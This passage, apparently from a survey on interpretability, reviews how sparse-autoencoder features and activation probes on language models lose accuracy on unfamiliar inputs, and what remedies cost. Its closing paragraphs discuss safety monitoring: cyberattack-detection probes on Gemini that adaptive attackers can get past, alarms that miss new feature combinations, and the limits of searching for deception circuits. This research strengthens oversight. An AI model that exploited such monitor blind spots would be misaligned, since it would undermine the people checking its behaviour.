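Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, with probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features. The feature probes generally did worse across eight datasets whose inputs differed from the training data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

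One feature seemed to stand for "living room". Its AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.99 on English text. On French text it fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The main problem was that the best feature had a narrower meaning than its English examples suggested. Kantamneni and colleagues had first suspected that irrelevant features were misleading the probe, but removing the features that looked least relevant helped only slightly on this task.

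Probes on raw activations aren't reliable either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2's activations for signs of whether a question has an answer. On the dataset used for the search, the best single autoencoder features were about 80% accurate and probes on raw activations about 90%. Results varied widely on other datasets. Both methods did well on equations with missing variables, but in one layer the probe did badly on questions about celebrities while some features did much better. The autoencoder also contained good features for several of the new datasets, but the search on the first dataset hadn't picked them.

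New combinations of familiar features can also cause failures. In the earlier example of three features stored in two units, suppose the sample contains only A together with B, and B together with C. A probe for A could learn to measure A minus C, which separates these two cases perfectly. If A and C appeared together at equal strength, the probe would read zero even though A is present. *Position* (2026) recommends testing for such shortcuts by changing the inputs in ways that break the shortcut but preserve the supposed mechanism.

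Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, held out some combinations of features in artificial data and found that both probes and sparse autoencoders failed on them. They then gave the correct dictionary to a method that searches for the best sparse description of each input separately. It recovered the features almost perfectly, so the activations contained the necessary information. The same search still did worse with the autoencoder's dictionary than with the correct one, because many of the learned directions were wrong. An older method learned better dictionaries when there were few features, but it also failed when there were many.

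In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in public use, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. One likely reason is that many probes average a score over all tokens. If ten tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 for an input of 20 tokens but 0.001 for one of 10,000. New designs that use the highest scores instead of the average did better on long inputs, but performing well across all the shifts in input they tested also required more varied training data.

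Some methods have passed such tests. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a language model has confused which piece of information in its prompt belongs to whom. The researchers trained the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. On all six models and under each change, the probe remained a better guide to errors than the model's own confidence.

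None of these studies repeats Friedman and colleagues' comparison of how closely a reduced model matches the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so they can't show whether the drop in fidelity on unfamiliar inputs shrinks in larger models. They do show that internal quantities in large models can lose their meaning on new inputs, and that this depends heavily on the property and on how the inputs change.

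### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to build the reduction from broader data, but this can make the reduced model larger. In the example with u and v, suppose half of a new sample consists of familiar inputs and the other half has v at 5 or −5. Now v varies more than u, but a model that kept only v would fail on half the familiar inputs. A method based on variance therefore has to keep both numbers, so it achieves no reduction.

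More data from the same source may also help with only part of the problem. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used eight times as much text to list the features that Llama-3-8B needs, the share of test inputs that needed a feature outside the list fell from 24.7% to 0.3%, but the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed. Collecting the right data can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that training their probes directly on long inputs would cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

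Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to match the training data to each model by training sparse autoencoders on text the model had generated without a prompt. They counted a feature as fake if it was active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. In five of seven models, training on the model's own text produced fewer fake features than training on web text. But for most models, two autoencoders trained from different random starts shared fewer features when trained on the model's text than when trained on web text. For the largest model, LLaMA 3.1-8B, the two shared only about 9% to 11% of their features after training on either kind of text. A model's unprompted text may also omit behaviour that appears only with unusual prompts.

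Reductions computed without data aren't affected by gaps in a sample of inputs. Exact merges preserve the network's output on every input, but they remove few units from trained networks. Approximations computed without data can still fail on some inputs, as the one that attends to a single position did on deeply nested brackets. Worst-case bounds cover every input in a stated range, but for networks with many inputs they are usually too loose to be useful.

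Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derived a bound on an average instead, which is easier to obtain:

original's loss ≤ reduced model's loss + reconstruction gap + missing-feature penalty + sampling margin

The reduced model uses only the listed features. The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss between the original model and the same model with the autoencoder inserted. The penalty is the largest possible difference in loss times the share of inputs that need an unlisted feature. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the four terms are about 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits per token, which add up to about 7.9. The original model's measured loss is about 5.3, and guessing uniformly among all tokens gives about 17.

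This bound is informative, but it is guaranteed only if new inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. It also limits only the original model's average error in predicting text, not how often the two models disagree on particular inputs.

One could monitor when a reduced model leaves its range by raising an alarm whenever an input activates a feature outside the list. Alarms would be rare at layer 30, where the list contains 130,700 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features, and new combinations of listed features would never trigger one.

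Monitoring only what the reduced model retains is risky too. In the example with u and v, an alarm for small values of u would catch the input with u = 0.2 but miss the one with u = 3 and v = −5, because that value of u is ordinary. Catching the second input requires checking v, which the reduced model lacks, so the original model must keep running too. For the same reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that finding no "deception circuits" in a simplified replacement doesn't show that the original has none.

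Using a probe already requires running the original network, so it is practical to pass borderline cases to a judge that needs more compute. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. It works only if the probe's score is borderline when its verdict is likely to be wrong. Attackers can look for requests that the probe scores as clearly acceptable, and the researchers report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt in this way.
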